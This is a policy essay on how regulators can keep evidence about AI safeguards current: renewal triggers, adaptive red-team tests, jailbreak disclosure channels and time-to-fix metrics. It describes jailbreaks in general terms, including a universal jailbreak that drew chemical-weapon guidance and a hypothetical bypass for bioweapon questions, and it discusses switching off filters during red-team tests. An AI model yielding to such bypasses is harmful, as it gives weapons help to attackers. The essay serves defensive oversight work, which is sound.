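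Attackers can make a test obsolete even if the company changes nothing, since many jailbreaking methods are public. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and plan attacks. A company that assumed in 2025 that terrorists wouldn't know how to jailbreak a chatbot would have to revise that assumption, and any safety case that relied on it.

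Finally, the same leak does more damage if the model is more capable, which is why Anthropic widened its safety margin for Fable 5.1 in September 2026. In the invented ransomware case, one in ten of the amateurs who got past the safeguard succeeded, causing five attacks a year. If a new model helps three in ten succeed, there would be 15 attacks a year, over the company's limit of ten, even though the safeguard is as hard to break as before.

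The stakes can also fall. Under the AI Code of Practice, developers don't have to protect a model from theft if it is less capable than one that anybody can already download. A regulator could similarly stop asking for new tests of a safeguard once attackers can easily get everything the safeguard protects from other sources.

### Dates and triggers

A regulator can renew evidence on fixed dates or after a trigger, such as a new version or a published jailbreak. Fixed dates work even if nobody notices a change, but they can leave long gaps. If a company tests every six months and new attacks appear at random times, the average attack is about 13 weeks old at the next test. A trigger is faster if someone notices the event and admits that it matters. If the company reacts within a week to 80% of new attacks and the others wait for the scheduled test, the average delay falls to about 3.4 weeks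 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 13).

Most existing regimes use some of each.

| Regime | Calendar rule | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EUCC security certificates | Normally expire after five years at most | A major change to the product, or a flaw that probably affects the certificate |
| Threat-led tests of EU financial firms | At least every three years, unless the supervisor changes the interval | None fixed for this test, though other security tests follow major changes |
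| Audits under the Digital Services Act | Every year | None for the audit, though platforms must assess risky new features before launch |
| VBSpam email tests | Every quarter | None |
| AI Code of Practice, reports on models | Every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for the model's safety no longer holds |

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers safeguards, requires developers, before they launch a model, to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why its risks are acceptable. They must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation, such as a near miss, a new tool for the model or a better way of testing it. They must also review their general safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is failing.

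A serious weakness of the six-month rule is that a developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed, even if attackers have learned a great deal in that time. A new attack should still trigger an update, but that depends on the developer noticing the attack and accepting that it undermines the earlier assessment.

The deadlines are also uneven. A company that deliberately makes a change requiring an update must finish the new assessment before releasing the change, but it has "a reasonable amount of time" when attackers find something new. EUCC has a similar imbalance. For safeguards against adaptive adversaries, new attacks should carry the stricter deadline, or at least a firm one as well.

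A better part of the Code requires developers to list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their explanation would stop being valid. A company could write something vague, such as "a significant change in the threat landscape", so the AI Office should insist on conditions that an outsider can check. For example, the explanation could expire if anyone finds a universal jailbreak in under 40 hours, or if the model's score on a test of hacking ability rises by ten points.

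Regulators could borrow two further ideas from security certification. Under the European Commission's 2025 amendment to EUCC, several minor changes can together amount to a major one. Without such a rule, an AI company could adjust its filter every week for a year and describe each adjustment as too small to need a test. Certification bodies can also suspend a certificate, usually for up to 42 days, while the vendor deals with a problem, and the Commission's rules require the vendor to tell its customers. An AI regulator could similarly suspend a test result once someone reports a credible bypass, and the company couldn't rely on that result until a tester had confirmed the fix.

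The Code will also become outdated. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review it at least every two years. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter also wanted a way to make emergency updates in very rare cases. That seems sensible, since many models stay on the market for less than two years.

### How the EU tests banks

The three-yearly tests in the table come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, which the European Union adopted to protect financial firms from cyberattacks and computer failures. DORA requires all but the smallest firms to test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Firms that supervisors select, mainly because their failure could harm the wider financial system, must also undergo the three-yearly tests, called threat-led penetration tests. In these, skilled attackers target the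 live systems that customers use, imitating the criminals or states most likely to attack the firm.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure. An outside firm first studies who might attack the bank and how, typically for about four weeks. The testers then attack for at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team and the bank's management know about the test, because security staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual. If the testers get stuck, the control team can, with the supervisor's agreement, give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. Afterwards the testers and the security staff replay the attack together, and the bank sends the supervisor its plan for fixing the weaknesses.

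An AI regulator could copy much of this. Without leg-ups, a strong outer layer can use up all the testers' time and leave the inner layers untested. If testers can't get past a chatbot's input filter in a month, for example, the company could switch the filter off for the second month.

Testing every three years would be far too infrequent for an AI model, whose filters may change every few weeks. But under DORA, the supervisor can demand the three-yearly test more often, and some firms that run central infrastructure for financial markets must check for vulnerabilities before they deploy new or changed software that supports a critical function. The FMA's *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, also lists larger changes, incidents and upgrades as reasons to test. An expensive test at long intervals is reasonable if cheaper tests take place in between and can bring the next expensive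 one forward.

### How a regulator hears about a new attack

A trigger for renewing evidence is useless if regulators don't hear about the event. Under the Code, a developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These deadlines are short, but they start only when the developer learns of its model's involvement. None of the four categories clearly covers a jailbreak that hasn't yet caused harm, though a warning would be most useful at that stage.

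Bounty programmes find jailbreaks earlier, but the regulator may never hear about them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic require confidentiality agreements from participants in their bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. A participant who finds that the same jailbreak works on a competitor's model isn't clearly allowed to warn the competitor.

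Keeping jailbreaks from criminals justifies delaying publication, and perhaps never publishing the exact prompts, but it does not justify leaving the regulator uninformed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want these agreements to let researchers notify governments and other affected companies. Legislators could go further and make any clause that prevents this unenforceable.

Researchers outside the bounty programmes have even fewer options. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only reply was automated. A regulator could easily check whether this one person's experience is typical by having researchers submit real jailbreaks to each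 company and timing the replies.

A company may also have a legal reason to ignore such emails. If it acknowledges a jailbreak and someone later uses that jailbreak to cause harm, the victims' lawyers can show that the company knew. The Code partly addresses this by not treating a report of a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing. A regulator could remove more of the incentive by starting the clock when a researcher sends a report, whether or not the company answers, so that staying silent would make the company's position worse.

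Some channels work better, such as the one Anthropic set up for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the US government's intervention. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The Code also prevents companies from blocking publication by independent evaluators for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. It's less clear that this protects someone who has joined a bounty programme and signed away the right to publish.

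Conventional software has had a central place to report flaws since 1988. The CERT Coordination Center, based at a US research institute, receives reports, contacts all the affected companies and publishes an advisory once a fix is available. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. Companies don't have to take part, so its early results will depend on their goodwill. If regulators received a copy of every report, they would at least know which companies had received one and done nothing.

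### Time to fix

A company that can't prevent every jailbreak can still quickly fix the ones it hears about. Time to fix is therefore worth measuring separately from how hard the safeguard is to break. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, policymakers and the public currently can't see how quickly companies respond. They propose an independent clearing house that would publish response times for each model.

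Figures on how long companies take to fix jailbreaks could settle a disagreement over whether quick fixes are possible. Google has said that jailbreaks require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" to fix, and gives this as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. If competitors usually fix similar jailbreaks within a week, Google's argument is weak. If everyone takes months, regulators should rely less on quick fixes when they decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

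Companies could make their average time to fix jailbreaks look better by leaving out the ones they haven't fixed. Suppose a company receives ten reports, fixes six in three days each and has left the other four open for 90 days. Its average is three days if it counts only the fixed cases. If it includes the open cases at their current age, the average is about 38 days (378 ÷ 10) and rises every day they stay open. The regulator should ask for the number of open cases and the age of each one.

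The definition of a fix matters as much as the dates. A company could block the exact words of a jailbreak within an hour and report it fixed, although a small change to the wording still works. It could also block the whole subject and stop students from asking about it. The person who found the jailbreak, or another tester, should therefore try variations for a few days before it counts as fixed, even if this raises the recorded time to fix from an hour to four days. The company should also measure false positives again before then.

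### One file, two events

In a hypothetical example, a regulator wants to know whether a skilled attacker with a month to work could get a company's model to help with a biological weapon. By the end of April, the company has submitted four items.

| Item | Date | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | 12 January | The model refused 2,985 of 3,000 harmful requests from public collections |
| Adaptive test | 20 February | Six experts found no universal jailbreak in 600 hours, and the filter wrongly blocked 0.5% of biology students' questions |
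| Misuse report | 31 March | The company banned 4,000 accounts, mostly for fraud |
| Audit | 30 April | Staff had opened 94 of 100 sampled alerts within a day |

On 1 June the company releases version 2, which has had further training and can search the web and run code. The filters are the same as before. On 20 June a researcher publishes a bypass that gets version 2 to answer most questions about biological weapons, and says it took 15 hours to find.

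The tester needs to repeat the fixed test on version 2 because the earlier result applies only to version 1. A computer can run the test in an afternoon, but the tester should use new questions in case version 2 learned the old ones in training. Even a perfect score would show only that the new version hasn't become worse at refusing ordinary attacks. The regulator asked about a skilled attacker, and the test was always of little use for answering that.

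Part of the adaptive test's result may still apply to version 2. If the experts attacked the filters separately in February, what they learned about the unchanged filters still applies to ordinary chat. EUCC lets laboratories reuse results in this way, and the Code doesn't require developers to repeat assessments that are still appropriate. But nobody in February tested what an attacker could do with web search and code, so the company can't apply the overall result to version 2.

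The bypass disproves any claim that version 2 has no universal jailbreak. Before ordering a new test, the regulator should have someone try the bypass on a stored copy of version 1. If it fails, the new version probably introduced the weakness, and the February result may have been right at the time. If it works, six experts missed the weakness in February. By the rule of three, their 600 hours without finding a jailbreak had suggested that an average search would take more than 200 hours, so the researcher may have been lucky, or the experts may not have been very good. The regulator should then be more sceptical of that team's other clean results.

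The company fixes the bypass, and a different team gets a month to attack version 2, starting with variations on the published method. The company also has to measure the filter's false positives again, because the 0.5% figure from February predates the fix.

The misuse report and its count of banned accounts were irrelevant to the question in March and still are in June. But the logs behind the report are now very useful, because the company can search them for the bypass and find out whether anyone used it between 1 June and 20 June, and what they obtained.

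Most of the audit still counts, because the company has the same staff and the same procedure for handling alerts. The regulator doesn't need another full audit after seven weeks, but it should ask for a small new sample, since web searches and code may produce kinds of alert that staff haven't seen before. The audit mainly helps the regulator estimate how long a successful attacker could continue unnoticed.

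The file contains no test of version 2 from before 1 June, which is the most damaging fact for the company. The company itself chose the new training and tools, and the Code requires a full assessment before a material change of this kind is released. A regulator could fault the company for the missing test even if the researcher had never published anything.

### Who can afford constant testing

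The main objection to frequent renewal is that it favours large companies. A company with billions in revenue can pay for a new adaptive test every few months, while a start-up might have to delay its product or sell itself to a competitor. Skilled testers are also scarce, and if they spend the year repeating old tests to meet deadlines, they have less time to look for new attacks.

Existing rules try to limit the burden. DORA exempts the smallest firms from its general testing requirements. By default, its threat-led tests apply only to firms above certain sizes, such as €150 billion a year in transactions for a payment company, but the supervisor can decide otherwise. The Code lets small companies give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help. The experts who led the drafting assumed only about five to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that the law's threshold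 for computing power could cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission changes it.

Exemptions based on size make less sense for AI than for banks. A small bank's failure does limited damage, but a small company's model can help a terrorist as much as a large company's if it is equally capable. For dangerous capabilities, regulators would do better to give small companies money or free testers than to excuse them from testing. Many small companies build on a large developer's model. DORA allows several banks that depend on the same supplier to share one test. AI companies could similarly share a test of the underlying model and its filters, and then each test only its own changes.

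Triggers can reduce the demand for testers if they require a full test only for large changes. Suppose ten companies each make six notable changes a year, and a full adaptive test takes three people four weeks. Fully testing every change would take 720 person-weeks, or 16 people working 45 weeks a year. If only 20 of the 60 changes need a full test and one person can check each of the others in two weeks, the total falls to 320 person-weeks, or about seven people. The saving depends on classifying changes correctly, so the regulator should occasionally order a full test of a change that the company called minor.

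The number of testers can also grow. The Code's drafters praised the UK's AI Security Institute for approaching talented people directly, paying them much more than is usual in government and hiring them quickly. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Lowering the standard for testers would be a worse solution. DORA normally requires an outside team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each, but it allows exceptions if the firm manages the extra risk. An AI regulator might need a similar exception, but a clean result from a less experienced team should count for less.

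These replies don't remove the shortage, and for the next few years regulators will probably have to choose which tests to postpone. A routine test of a fraud filter could reasonably slip by a month or two. But the regulator should keep at least one expert team free for the days after someone publishes a serious bypass, because it can't schedule that work in advance and attackers will start using the bypass at once.
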